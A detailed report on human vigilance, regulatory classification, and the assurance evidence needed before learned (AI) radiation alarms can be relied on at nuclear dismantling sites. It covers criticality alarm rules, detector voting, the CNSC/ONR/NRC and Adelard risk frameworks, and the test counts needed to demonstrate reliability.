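Fortin and colleagues also describe how a surveyor listening to a detector gets used to a gradually changing background without effort. They propose a fixed rule that reproduces much of this skill by comparing each reading with others taken a little earlier and a little later. In simulations, the rule kept to the chosen error rates better than older rules, provided that the contamination was confined to a small area and the analyst chose a suitable distance between readings.

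### Fatigue, false alarms and trust in machines

People watching for rare signals tend to miss more of them as time goes on. Norman Mackworth showed this in the 1940s with volunteers who watched a clock-like pointer for occasional double jumps and missed more of them after the first half hour. The surveyors in the NRC's simulations showed no such decline in a limited test of longer sessions, though the NRC cautioned that other people in other conditions might. Falling vigilance matters much less with a fixed monitor that sounds a horn than with scanning or watching a display, because the operator doesn't have to keep watching for the signal.

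Expectations also affect what people report. The NRC notes that a surveyor who thinks contamination is unlikely may need a stronger signal before deciding it is present. People learn to expect nothing after repeated false alarms. Border crossings are an extreme case, as Sanquist, Doctor and Parasuraman explain in *Designing Effective Alarms for Radiation Detection in Homeland Security Screening* (2008). Large fixed monitors scan vehicles for smuggled nuclear material, but naturally radioactive goods often set them off and smuggling is very rare, so any one alarm is extremely unlikely to indicate a real threat.

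In laboratory experiments reported in 1995, Getty, Swets and colleagues found that people reacted more slowly to a warning when a smaller share of the warnings was genuine, and Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that most participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. If a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to about a quarter. A crew that did this in the forty-monitor example would respond to about 1% of alarms. Evacuation procedures make that unlikely at a nuclear site, where workers are more likely to leave slowly or check the filter carelessly. The participants also had much less to lose than a worker in a room that might contain plutonium.

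Operators can also rely too much on an alarm that is nearly always right. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it noticed the event 59% of the time. Students without the aid noticed 97% of the same events, although both groups could see the same gauges. Similarly, a technician who trusts a learned alarm that suppresses other alarms may stop checking the readings when no alarm sounds.

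Nuclear plants have shifted some of the work of inspecting metal parts with ultrasound from people to machines. The machines record the signals and their positions, while people still set up the equipment and interpret the data. In *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants*, Sanquist and Harrison (2021) use operating experience from two American plants, Shearon Harris and Palisades, to analyse what affects human performance in these automated examinations.

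The clearest measurement of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall.

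Technicians could lose practice in a similar way. If ten of them share 210 false alarms a year, each investigates about 21. A learned alarm that removed 90% of these would leave each technician with about two. Technicians would then have more reason to take an alarm seriously, but they would be less practised at finding its cause. Drills could replace some of the lost practice, particularly if they included real filters and misleading readings.

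### Causes outside the model

The main argument for keeping a person involved is that people can recognise causes of an alarm that the instrument was not designed to identify. Machines and people already divide the work this way at border crossings. HSToday, reporting on a review by the US government's audit office, describes how a vehicle that sets off an alarm goes to a separate inspection area, where an officer looks for the source with a hand-held detector. The officer can open the container and find a load of ceramic tiles, which the monitor's count alone could not confirm.

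A worked example in the NRC's guidance applies the same kind of reasoning to recorded data. An analyst calculates one alarm level for a whole site, the average plus three standard deviations, which is about 11,200 counts a minute. The data have two peaks because the surveyors crossed both soil and roads, and roads give lower readings. Calculated separately, the alarm level is about 10,800 for soil and 9,200 for roads. The road level reveals a possible hot spot on the road, which the single level would have hidden.

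The choice of background can matter even more. In a staged survey at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, researchers hid ten caesium-137 sources. An analyst who set the alarm level from clean ground would have found all ten, with two false detections, but only five if they had applied the same formula to data that included the sources. The readings alone did not show which ground was clean, so someone had to know that already.

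People also get causes wrong, sometimes for years. Staff blamed radon for false alarms like those at Brennilis, and staff at Bruce Power trusted an outdated activity ratio. In both cases, experience had supported the wrong explanation until new measurements exposed the mistake.

These cases suggest that technicians have an advantage in finding causes mainly because they can collect more evidence. A technician who only looks at the alarm screen and decides it is "probably radon again" gives up most of that advantage. The cases do not show how often technicians identify the right cause, because nobody counted the ordinary alarms in between. Technicians would also find it hard to learn that rate on the job, since someone who sees one or two real events in a career gets little feedback on how to recognise them.

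### Where a fair comparison is possible

Noticing is the only one of the three tasks on which a person and a learned alarm can be compared fairly today. Researchers can hide sources of known strength, give both the same passes of the same detector, set both to the same rate of false detections, and compare their scores on the sensitivity index, d′. Both scores have to come from the same experiment, because d′ rises with the strength of the source. The neural network that Woldegiorgis and colleagues trained on air-monitor spectra had a 95% detection rate with 1% false alarms, which corresponds to a d′ of about 4, against 1.8 for the surveyor listening to continuous clicks. These two figures can't be compared fairly because the tests used different sources and detectors.

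The NRC's blind trials come closest to the right design, but they used a fixed rule instead of a learned one. A new trial would need to record individual counts rather than a smoothed rate, so that the model received everything the surveyor heard. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 71% and 58%, it would need about 210 encounters with a source for the surveyors and another 210 for the model, or fewer if both were tested on the same encounters.

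A fair comparison of technicians and models at finding the causes of alarms would need a set of real alarms, each with a laboratory-confirmed cause and a record of everything the technician could have known at the time. Tests of learned detectors have so far mostly supplied only instrument readings. Restricting technicians to the same readings would give both sides equal information, but it would deny technicians the work log, the second monitor's readings and the swab results. It would be better to give the model those records too, but licensees would first have to start keeping them in a form a computer can use.

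Researchers cannot score an operator's choice of response against a single correct answer, because two careful licensees with the same evidence could weigh dose against lost working hours differently, as they could when setting an alarm threshold. Researchers can measure how quickly people leave a room, whether they follow the written procedure, and the total dose and lost working hours from each choice.

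## How regulators decide how much may depend on an alarm

A licensee cannot decide alone how far to trust an alarm. It must explain to the regulator what would protect people in each foreseeable accident, and the alarm is usually one of several protections. The more safety depends on the alarm, the more proof the regulator requires. As of December 2026, no nuclear regulator appears to have published rules specific to learned radiation alarms, so a licensee that wants to use one must justify it under a regulatory system designed for pumps, valves and conventional software.

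### Safety functions, reliance and grading

A safety function is a task that must succeed to prevent or limit harm, such as warning workers to leave a contaminated room. An air monitor can give that warning, as can a technician who takes a sample. Reliance is how much the safety case, the licensee's written argument that the work is safe, depends on a particular device or person performing correctly.

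A licensee can express reliance as a number. Suppose that cutting up plutonium equipment releases a large cloud of dust once in ten years, and that an unmasked worker who stayed for the whole shift would receive more than 20 mSv. If the licensee wants such a dose to occur at most once in 1,000 years:

highest acceptable failure probability of the warning = (1 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 10) = 1 in 100

If the crew also wears masks that would prevent the dose in nine releases out of ten, and masks and warnings fail independently, the warning may fail one time in ten because the safety case relies less on the same monitor. With or without masks, the allowed failure rate has to cover every step: the dust must reach the sampler, the instrument must recognise it, and people must hear the horn and leave. If people fail to leave in 0.5% of cases, that uses half of a 1% allowance before any detector failures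 are counted.

Under the graded approach, requirements are stricter where failure would have worse consequences. The IAEA's general safety requirements on radiation protection, GSR Part 3, base the strictness of control on how likely and how large exposures could be. Its decommissioning requirements, GSR Part 6, apply the same principle to planning dismantling and assessing its safety. The approach is still spreading to national rules. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a graded approach to managing workers' doses, based on risk and operational circumstances, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*.

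Grading lets a licensee relax some requirements as radioactive material leaves the site, but the hazard does not fall steadily. A crew opening a sealed glove box may temporarily depend more on its air monitor than anyone did while the plant was running. A classification from the operating years can therefore be too lenient as well as too strict.

### Classifying three monitors

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British regulator, judges safety cases against its *Safety Assessment Principles*. Under these, the licensee first sorts safety functions into category A (a principal role in nuclear safety), B (a significant contribution) and C (any other contribution). It then puts the equipment into class 1, 2 or 3, depending on how much the function relies on it. The main considerations are what happens if the function fails, how soon it happens, and what else would prevent the harm.

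ONR's guidance gives a rough failure rate for each class. Class 3 equipment may fail between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 times it is needed, and class 2 equipment between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The warning in the plutonium example, at 1 in 100, is on the boundary between the two. Under the principles, a passive barrier is also preferable to an automatic device, which is preferable to a person who has to act. An evacuation alarm is low in this order, so an inspector would ask about the containment tent before asking about the monitor.

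The international standard IEC 61226 sorts the instrument functions of nuclear power plants into categories A to C. A function's category determines how strictly engineers must develop its software. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), lists IEC 60880 as the software standard for category A and IEC 62138 as the standard for categories B and C.

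The table applies this reasoning to three common monitors. Its categories are examples, because the licensee proposes the actual categories for each site and the regulator can disagree.

| Monitor | If it stays silent | How soon harm follows | What else prevents harm | Likely category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air monitor beside plutonium cutting | Workers breathe the dust | Minutes to hours | Tent, extraction, masks | B if the crew is unmasked, otherwise C |
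| Exit contamination monitor | Someone carries contamination out | Hours to days | Changing-room surveys, a second monitor at the gate | C |
| Discharge monitor on a stack | A release continues | Minutes to hours | Filters upstream of the stack | C, or B if it also has to stop the release |

In air at a thousand times the plutonium limit, a hood that cuts intake by a factor of 1,000 reduces a worker's dose from about 10 to 0.01 mSv an hour. The monitor's main use is then to show that something has gone wrong with the work. People outside the tent wear no hoods, so a monitor in the corridor may need a higher category than the one next to the saw, even though its readings will usually be lower.

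There is time to check an alarm at an exit monitor, because the person is standing still at a barrier and a second measurement takes a minute. A false alarm does little harm. But if the monitor loses sensitivity, it will keep letting contaminated people through until a survey or routine check exposes the fault, and by then the contamination may be in cars and homes.

The filters mostly determine how much may depend on a discharge monitor's alarm. At the Hanford laboratory that Rishel and Barnett studied, doses from the stack were so small that very little depended on the alarm. More depends on a monitor that automatically closes a drain valve, because it works without anyone responding and the liquid leaves the site if it fails.

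A supplier therefore cannot assign a learned monitor a single category, because the same model could be in category B in one room and C in the next, and might change category when the crew takes off its masks.

### Criticality alarms

Regulators do not let operators decide whether to leave when a criticality alarm sounds. A criticality, or accidental nuclear chain reaction, can give people nearby a fatal dose in less than a second, too fast for any alarm to prevent. The alarm exists to get everyone else away, because the reaction may continue or repeat. At Tokaimura in Japan in 1999, it went on for about 20 hours.

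The American rule, section 70.24 of Title 10 of the federal code (eCFR, *Criticality accident requirements*), applies to licensees allowed to hold more than a stated amount of fissile material, such as 450 grams of plutonium or 700 grams of uranium-235. The limits halve if large amounts of graphite, heavy water or beryllium may be present, because these make a chain reaction easier. In every area where staff handle, use or store the material, the alarm system must be able to detect a criticality that delivers 20 rads at two metres within one minute. For gamma rays, that is about 200 mSv, or ten times the usual annual limit for a worker. Two detectors must cover each area.

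The licensee's procedures must ensure that all personnel withdraw when the alarm sounds, so nobody in the room has to decide whether it is real. The licensee must also hold drills, and it names in advance the people who will determine the cause of an alarm. People still exercise judgement before the alarm, when they choose the detectors' positions and settings, and again after everyone has left.

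An older version of the rule, still open to companies that held a licence before December 1974, shows how simple the calculation can be. The system must detect a criticality that produces 300 rems an hour at one foot. No detector may be more than 120 feet away, and the alarm must sound at a level between 5 and 20 millirems an hour. Radiation from a small source weakens with the square of the distance:

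dose rate at 120 feet = 300 ÷ 120² = 0.0208 rems an hour, or about 21 millirems an hour

This is just above the highest permitted alarm level, so a detector at the greatest allowed distance would still respond if nothing blocked the radiation. According to the rule, the lower limit is meant to avoid false alarms. Five millirems an hour is 0.05 mSv an hour, roughly 500 times the natural background.

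The margin is even larger under the newer requirement. A criticality that gave 20 rads at two metres in a minute would produce about 36 mSv an hour at the same distance as before, if all the radiation is counted as gamma rays. This is about 180 times the highest alarm level in the older version. Walls and machinery would reduce the margin, but it would still be far larger than that of the air monitor in the earlier example, where the alarm threshold was 43 counts above a background of 100.

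### Voting between detectors

People run from the building when a criticality alarm sounds, so a false alarm can cause injuries on the stairs. ANSI/ANS's *Criticality accident alarm system* (1997), the American industry standard also known as ANSI/ANS-8.3, and its international counterpart, ISO 7753, therefore let designers require two or more detectors to respond together before the alarm sounds, an arrangement called voting. Section 70.24 requires two detectors in each area but does not include a rule on voting. Covering an area twice reduces misses and voting reduces false alarms, but a system needs a third detector to do both well.

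The table compares four arrangements using simple, invented figures. Each detector gives one false signal a year, lasting ten seconds, and has an unnoticed fault 1% of the time.

| Arrangement | False alarms | Chance of silence in a real criticality |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1 a year | 1% |
| Two detectors, either can sound the alarm | 2 a year | 0.01% |
| Two detectors, both must respond | 1 in 1.6 million years | 2% |
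| Three detectors, any two must respond | 1 in 530,000 years | 0.03% |

The very long intervals are based only on coincidences between independent faults. In practice, a power surge or an X-ray source brought in to inspect a weld could set off several detectors at once, so a real system would give false alarms much more often than the table suggests, though still far less often than a single detector.

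Voting would help much less with learned alarms, because three copies of one neural network, trained on the same data, would probably all make the same mistake about the same dust. CNSC, ONR and NRC similarly warn that one flaw in an AI installed at several reactors could cause failures at all of them. Two methods that fail for different reasons, such as a network and an alpha-beta coincidence circuit, would help a licensee more.

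### Why a simple rule was enough

Regulators could accept a fixed rule for criticality alarms because these alarms are an unusually simple case. The signal is far above the background, so detecting it doesn't require complex analysis. A technician can test a detector by holding a small source to it and checking that it responds at the right dose rate. The correct response to an alarm is always to leave, whether or not the reaction has stopped, and a minute spent checking could be fatal.

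Air monitors share only the last of these features, which is that people leave first and check afterwards. Their signal is weak and easily confused with radon and dust, so a learned method could help with them, though it would add almost nothing to a criticality alarm.

Regulators also drop the criticality alarm requirement where something else prevents the accident. Section 50.68 of the same code, which eCFR publishes under the same title, lets power reactor licensees meet a set of preventive conditions instead, including a limit on how many fuel assemblies staff may handle at once. FindLaw's *Criteria for nuclear criticality safety* also exempts dry storage areas where the material is already packaged in its stored configuration. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Licensing Rewrite for Advanced Nuclear Fuel Infrastructure* reports that in June 2026 the NRC proposed extending relief to any case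 where a licensee demonstrates that the laws of physics make a criticality not credible. The comment period closed on August 10.

The requirement depends on how much fissile material the licence allows the site to hold. During dismantling, a room that still holds a few grams therefore needs an alarm for as long as the licence allows the site more than the stated amounts. The licensee has to change the licence or obtain an exemption before it can switch that alarm off. A room with no fissile material left in it no longer needs an alarm.

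ANSI/ANS-8.3 itself is less flexible. A notice on the standard warns that it does not necessarily reflect newer initiatives on graded approaches. Uniform strictness has drawbacks, but when an alarm sounds, nobody has to argue about whether to take it seriously.

### The 2024 grid of autonomy and consequence

CNSC, ONR and NRC sort uses of AI by how serious a failure of the AI could be for safety or security, and by how autonomous the AI is, from helping a person decide to acting with little or no human involvement. This gives a grid of four regions. This version of the grid adds the monitor examples. The regulators' own examples for region 3 are tools that help design or maintain safety systems, and their examples for region 4 are AI-optimised control and protection algorithms.

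| | AI informs a person's decision | AI acts, and people have little chance to check first |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has minimal or no safety effect** | Region 1: suggests why an exit monitor sounded | Region 2: orders a repeat measurement at the exit |
| **Failure could be significant** | Region 3: advises whether a plutonium alarm was dust before the crew returns | Region 4: silences an air alarm before anyone hears it |

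Regions 3 and 4 differ in whether someone can verify the model's output in time. After an evacuation, a technician can wait three hours and count the filter again, so bad advice from a model is dangerous only if the technician skips the check. When a model silences an alarm, nobody knows there is anything to verify. A network can move from region 3 to region 4 with no change in its error rate when the licensee changes its authority, meaning what it may do unaided.

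A model that can only add alarms to those of a fixed rule cannot create a new missed event, so it seems to fit clearly in region 2. However, the regulators warn that an AI system can also cause harm indirectly. In their example, a system recommends less maintenance on a turbine, which then trips more often. Each trip can shut down the reactor, so the reactor's protection system has to operate more often than its designers intended. Extra false alarms could similarly cause indirect harm by making a crew slower to respond to the next alarm.

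In their joint paper of September 2024, the regulators wrote that no method existed to quantify the probability that an AI component within a system would fail. On this view, a licensee whose safety case needs a warning that fails at most once in 100 releases cannot show that the network meets that limit. Test scores are not enough, because they do not measure how the network performs when conditions differ from those in its training and test data.

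Regulators advise licensees to obtain the reliability from the rest of the system, by choosing the simplest suitable technology and using conventional components to limit what the AI can do. Suppose a network is allowed to suppress an air alarm that it attributes to dust, but a fixed rule always sounds the horn at 40 DAC-hours. Each DAC-hour corresponds to a dose of 0.01 mSv, so an unmasked worker could receive at most about 0.4 mSv before the horn sounds. A licensee can defend this limit without knowing how often the network fails, but it works only if the sampler draws the same air the worker breathes and dust alone does not trigger the fixed rule.

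In some cases the regulators would tolerate failure for a larger benefit. They mention a robot that takes over hazardous work in a glove box, where the reduction in workers' doses could far outweigh a negligible risk of damage to the box. A licensee might make a similar argument for an alarm that halved needless evacuations, if it could show that the alarm missed no more real events than before.

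The three regulators state that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and that if one of them accepts a use of AI, the others may still refuse it.

### The 2026 route map for the UK regulator

ONR commissioned a more detailed scheme from Adelard, a British consultancy that specialises in safety-critical systems. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (final version, March 4, 2026) proposes how the regulator and the industry could move from harmless uses of AI to demanding ones. It contains two risk tables.

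The first table ranks risk by autonomy. Systems that inform or advise are low risk, those with limited control are medium, and fully autonomous ones are high. Adelard adds that these levels are relative, not absolute. An advisory system that misleads operators about a critical decision can still be very dangerous.

The second table considers how much a failure would affect safety functions and whether anyone would notice it.

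| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect (safety-related) | Significant effect (safety-critical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Failures detectable** | Low | Low | Medium |
| **Failures undetectable** | Low | Medium | High |

Detectability is a useful addition to the 2024 grid because it separates false alarms from missed events. A false alarm is easy to detect because somebody checks it, but a missed event leaves the display looking normal, which is what Adelard means by an output that is plausible but wrong. A learned air alarm with a safety-related role would therefore rate low for false alarms and medium for missed events, and a licensee should use the worse rating.

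Adelard leaves the frequency of failure out of this table because it may be hard to determine for AI, for example when distribution shift causes the failure. The three regulators had described the same difficulty 18 months earlier.

The route map then sets out four stages of deployment:

| Stage | Kind of system | Adelard's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure has little or no direct effect on safety | Drawing operators' attention to particular alerts, predicting maintenance |
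| 2 | Safety-related, but conventional devices or people can catch most failures | A trip function with a conventional system or an operator as backup |
| 3 | Safety-related and hard to monitor, but with tolerable consequences | A neural network whose decisions a simpler model can veto, in a plant that has a safe state |
| 4 | Safety-critical, under tight restrictions | None named |

Alert-ranking belongs to stage 1 only if the licensee can show that it does not interfere with a safety function. A ranking that reorders entries on a screen, while every horn still sounds, would probably qualify. But if one technician covers forty monitors, the technician may not get to the last alarm on the list for an hour. If people are still in the room during that hour, the ranking has delayed a safety function and no longer qualifies. A licensee could keep the ranking in stage 1 by applying it only to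 alarms that have already led to an evacuation.

More surprisingly, Adelard also puts the trip function in stage 2, although a trip acts without human approval. Its reason is that the function has a backup. If the AI fails to trip, the conventional system or the operator does it, and if the AI trips needlessly, the plant loses production. A learned alarm that could trigger a room's evacuation would fit the same description if it ran alongside the existing fixed-rule alarm, but not if it could overrule that alarm, because the fixed-rule alarm is the backup.

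Stage 4 depends on ALARP, the British legal test that risk be as low as reasonably practicable. The licensee must reduce a risk unless the cost, effort or time would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This test can count for or against a learned alarm. If a network demonstrably caught plutonium releases that the old formula missed, and cost little, a licensee might have to explain why it had not installed one. But Adelard considers present methods of assurance immature for safety-critical uses and expects them to favour explainable models over those that learn best.

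Adelard's timetable allows one to two years for identifying the gaps, one to five for the first low-integrity systems, and three to ten for complex ones such as AI in control rooms. Adelard judges that the British nuclear industry is still early in the first period. Its examples concern the control and instrumentation of operating plant, and nobody has yet tested the scheme on an alarm at a dismantling site.

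ONR has not adopted the route map as policy. It has also examined AI proposals with developers in a "sandbox", where regulators discuss a possible use before anyone applies for permission. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* states that the results are not a formal regulatory position and that an independent team would assess any real application.

### The American assessment

The NRC first checked whether its existing rules would hinder the use of AI. The Southwest Research Institute examined the NRC's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways of meeting the rules. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the analysts asked whether AI could be used within each guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow it, and whether the guide included guidance for reviewers on evaluating it. They found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them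 into eight groups.

Three of the groups are relevant to alarms. Guides in one group imply that a person will take an action. The largest group covers periodic testing, monitoring and reporting, and its wording also assumes that people do this work. Guides in the third group imply that only certified professionals may carry out certain radiation safety tasks, which reflects the NRC's underlying requirements.

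Most NRC regulations, by contrast, require that something happen without specifying who or what must do it. Their wording would probably do little to prevent a learned model from calculating airborne plutonium, but it might prevent one from replacing the technician who verifies the alarm. The criticality rule, for example, requires the licensee to designate "responsible individuals" to determine the cause of the alarm.

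The institute recommended general guidance on data quality, testing for rare events and fail-safe design. Fail-safe design would include recognising when the input is very different from the training data, which a monitor at a dismantling site would need to do from its first day. Lamb records in *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* that industry representatives asked for sandboxes like the British one.

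An NRC working group then considered nine ways to proceed. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) lists five kinds of guidance document among the preferred options, and new rulemaking, reliance on industry standards and making no change among the less desirable ones. The group also observed that, without guidance, applicants and reviewers both struggle to judge whether an application is complete. Earlier that year, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), Dennis called federal regulations "fairly flexible" but added that verifying how well people can explain and interpret an AI system was more nuanced.

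The position has changed little since. The NRC's page on the subject, updated on November 5, 2026, calls the current framework "generally sufficient" for "SI" (super intelligence), though more guidance may help in some areas. NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that an executive order of September 29, 2026 prompted the new term, which covers the same technologies and systems as AI did. A small neural network in an air monitor would therefore count as SI.

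The NRC's closest work to a learned alarm is a tabletop exercise on machine learning that monitors the condition of equipment. Condition monitoring is an easier case than a radiation alarm because people usually have days to check a worn pump. The team presented a draft report in March 2026, according to the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. *Status report on regulatory criteria*, a review from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, found that nuclear plants were using AI only for purposes unrelated to safety.

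### France, the IAEA and the EU AI Act

France has the most advanced learned air monitor for dismantling sites but appears to have no published rule on such devices. ASNR, the French regulator, is working with the NRC and the German research organisation GRS on AI in regulation, but the NRC describes that project as a framework for language-processing tools, such as software that classifies written event reports. ASNR also employs designers of the neural network that Roblin and colleagues described. If EDF applied to use it at Brennilis, ASNR would be judging its own researchers' work and would need reviewers who had no part in the design.

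The IAEA has so far offered technical advice on AI in NR-T-1.26, a report in its Nuclear Energy Series, and plans a further technical document. Neither type of publication has the standing of a safety standard such as GSR Part 3. The agency's innovation network also has a working group on AI, but Dennis describes the network's purpose as supporting plants that are running or will soon start, which leaves out dismantling.

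The European Union's AI Act sets binding requirements for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, documentation and human oversight. A 2026 amendment postponed these requirements to December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. A radiation alarm at a dismantling site could fall into one of these categories, but probably does not.

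The Act's list of uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity. An alarm at an operating reactor might qualify, but a closed plant supplies no electricity. If the two share a site and a monitoring system, as sometimes happens, the licensee would need legal advice. The product route covers goods such as machinery and lifts when the law requires an outside body to check them. A stand-alone radiation monitor is not one of these goods. A learned detector that stops a remote-controlled cutting machine might count as a safety component of machinery, although EU machinery law excludes some equipment for nuclear installations. For most learned alarms at a French site, the conditions that ASNR attaches to the work would therefore matter more than the Act. British sites are outside the Act's territory.

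## The evidence required before software is relied upon

Once a licensee and its regulator agree how much may depend on an alarm, the licensee has to show that the alarm is good enough for that role. Conventional monitors go through a settled procedure that starts in a test laboratory and continues for as long as the instrument is in use. A learned alarm can go through the same procedure, but several of the steps provide much less evidence about it.

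### Tests and standards for conventional monitors

In a type test, a laboratory checks the design of a new model by measuring how a few examples respond to radiation, heat, humidity and electrical interference. The test follows the IEC standard for that kind of instrument. For air monitors, IEC 61578 gives methods for testing radon compensation. The laboratory exposes the monitor to air containing a known amount of radon decay products and checks how much artificial activity it wrongly reports.

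A technician calibrates each instrument individually by measuring a source of known activity and working out the factor that converts counts into becquerels. Between calibrations, staff hold a small sealed source in front of the detector and compare the reading with earlier ones. This source check quickly reveals a dead detector or drifting electronics, but it does not test the pump, the filter or the subtraction of radon.

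Engineers can learn a lot about a fixed rule from these few tests because they know its formula. The short version of the four-window formula, R1 − K × R2, has a single constant. Once a laboratory has checked the formula at a few radon concentrations, an engineer can calculate the result at all the others and work out how a dusty filter will affect it. Engineers cannot do this for a network that takes the whole spectrum as input. If a spectrum has 100 energy bands and the count in each band can take only ten values, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible spectra, and good results on a few of them do not show that the network will work on the rest.

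Source checks are also less informative for a learned alarm. A sealed source produces a clean peak, unaffected by radon or dust. A network could detect that peak every morning and still miss plutonium in a cloud of concrete dust. Staff could also replay difficult stored spectra through the software each week to confirm that nobody has altered it since the last full test.

The software standards IEC 60880 and IEC 62138 govern how engineers write the requirements, design and code the program, test it and control later changes. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for British inspectors, treats chips with programmable circuits the same way, so a supplier can't avoid these demands by building a neural network into hardware.

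### Production excellence and independent confidence building

British inspectors expect the case for safety software to have two parts, which they call legs.

The first leg is production excellence, which means the supplier shows that it did every stage of the work well, from the first specification to the commissioned system. The supplier follows current standards, runs a modern quality system and tests every function. People who did not design the system check each stage against the one before. After installation, they also show that the software works properly with the plant.

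The second leg is independent confidence building. A team with no ties to the supplier examines the finished software, preferably with different methods from the supplier's. It also reviews how the supplier made the software and whether the tests covered enough. If the team finds many faults, they cast doubt on the first leg, because a good process should have removed them.

*Regulatory expectations for justification of COTS devices in the UK* (Parkes, 2022) presents the same two legs for commercial off-the-shelf devices, which include many air monitors. For these devices, the licensee needs the manufacturer's help with the first leg, but manufacturers may not want to share their test reports, let alone their training data.

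ONR limits what a licensee may claim without this work. Without a robust justification, the licensee should assume that a computer-based system fails about three times in ten. With the best justification available today, it may claim one failure in 10,000 for a single system. In the earlier plutonium example, the licensee wanted serious doses to occur at most once in 1,000 years. An alarm that fails three times in ten would allow one every 33 years, or every 333 years if masks work in nine releases out of ten. Both results miss the target, so even a modest claim for the alarm needs both legs.

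The licensee can't make up the difference by adding more weak systems. ONR limits the combined credit for several of them to roughly a factor of ten, because their software might all fail for the same reason.

ONR relies mainly on checks of the design and the process because software reliability is hard to quantify. It also highly recommends statistical testing, which EDF Energy (2012) included in the software part of a reactor safety report. For most figures, ONR expects a conservative estimate at a confidence of 95 to 99%.

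### Where learned software breaks the pattern

Both legs compare a product with its specification. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), the companion study to the route map for ONR, argues that a learned component usually has no complete specification. Engineers can state a general aim, such as sounding the alarm for plutonium and not for dust, but they can't specify the right answer for every spectrum. If they could, they would program those answers directly and would not need AI.

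In practice, a network's training data become its specification, so a wrong label is an error in the specification. Suppose a developer labelled the spectra from the Brennilis alarms "no plutonium", although no published analysis had ruled it out. If there was plutonium on the filters, the developer would be training the network not to raise an alarm for it.

The effects of a correction are also harder to contain in a neural network. An engineer who finds a fault in conventional software changes the faulty lines and retests the functions that depend on them, but retraining a network can change its output for any spectrum, including those it used to classify correctly. According to Adelard, even the order of the training examples can significantly affect the result.

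A network's errors can look plausible, since a network that misclassifies plutonium as dust shows a low reading. Errors can also occur far from the borderline cases that testers usually choose.

A network can give the right answers for the wrong reason. Adelard describes how a medical network might learn to recognise a hospital's name on X-ray images, because most of the positive examples came from that hospital. A network for air monitors could similarly learn to recognise some trace of the program that simulated the plutonium in its training data, such as a slightly too smooth peak.

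Good development practice and independent checking both provide weaker evidence for a neural network than for ordinary software. Good practice helps because it finds and removes faults at each stage, but nobody can trace a network's error back to one design decision. Development practice for networks is also still experimental and changes quickly. An independent team can check the ordinary code around the network for faults such as crashes, but it can examine the network mostly by feeding in spectra and checking the output. A review of machine learning in the nuclear industry by Sweden's radiation safety authority, SSM (2025), identified data problems and "black box" methods as obstacles.

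### Adelard's conclusion on serious failures

Adelard calls the difficulties of specification and testing "effectively insurmountable" with current technology for all but the simplest applications. It concludes that nobody can yet show an AI component to be as reliable as conventional software. ONR concludes from the study that research has so far found no suitable way to assure safety and security where an AI failure would have significant consequences, but it is starting to see signs that a well-designed surrounding system could make an adequate case possible in some applications.

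Adelard therefore shifts the argument from the network to the system around it. A licensee could show that the system stays safe whatever the network does, that something else prevents the harm, or that the network removes more risk than it adds.

The licensee could use the first argument for a network that sorts alarms after everyone has left the room, provided that a technician still counts every filter before the crew returns. A network that can delay an alarm needs the second argument, with a backup such as the fixed rule that always sounds the horn at 40 DAC-hours. The third argument would suit a network that catches releases the present alarm misses, but the licensee would have to know how often each alarm misses a release, which is the hardest figure to obtain.

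The system also needs a way to detect conditions that the tests did not cover. Adelard advises against relying heavily on software designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs, because it learned from the same data as the network. A direct measurement would be easier to defend. For example, the system could return to the fixed rule whenever an optical dust counter measured coarser or thicker dust than any in the tests. But if the tests covered only clean air, this would switch the network off in the dusty conditions that cause most false alarms.

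Much of Adelard's argument concerns images, video and language models. An alpha spectrum is far simpler than these, and physicists know why each peak is where it is, so an air alarm may be among the "simplest" applications that Adelard exempts in its conclusion. The licensee would have to persuade the regulator of this. However, IRSN's first simulation gave the wrong spectrum even for plain alumina, which suggests that the problem is less simple than it looks.

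### 299 events without a miss

Statistical testing counts the network's failures without examining its internal workings. Adelard accepts that it makes practical sense to treat these failures as random.

Suppose a licensee wants to show with 95% confidence that an alarm catches at least 99% of real events of a stated size. If the true figure were only 99%, the chance of catching n independent events in a row would be 0.99ⁿ. The test has to be long enough to make such a lucky run unlikely:

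0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1

The licensee therefore needs 299 events without a miss. A site with two real events a year would take about 150 years to record that many, and its decommissioning should be finished well before then.

| To show with 95% confidence that the alarm catches at least | Events needed with no miss | Events needed with one miss | Years with no miss, at two events a year |
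|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 15 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 150 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 1,500 |

An alarm has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. With a true detection rate of 99.5%, it would have only a 22% chance of detecting all 299 test events. With a true rate of 99.9%, the chance would be 74%.

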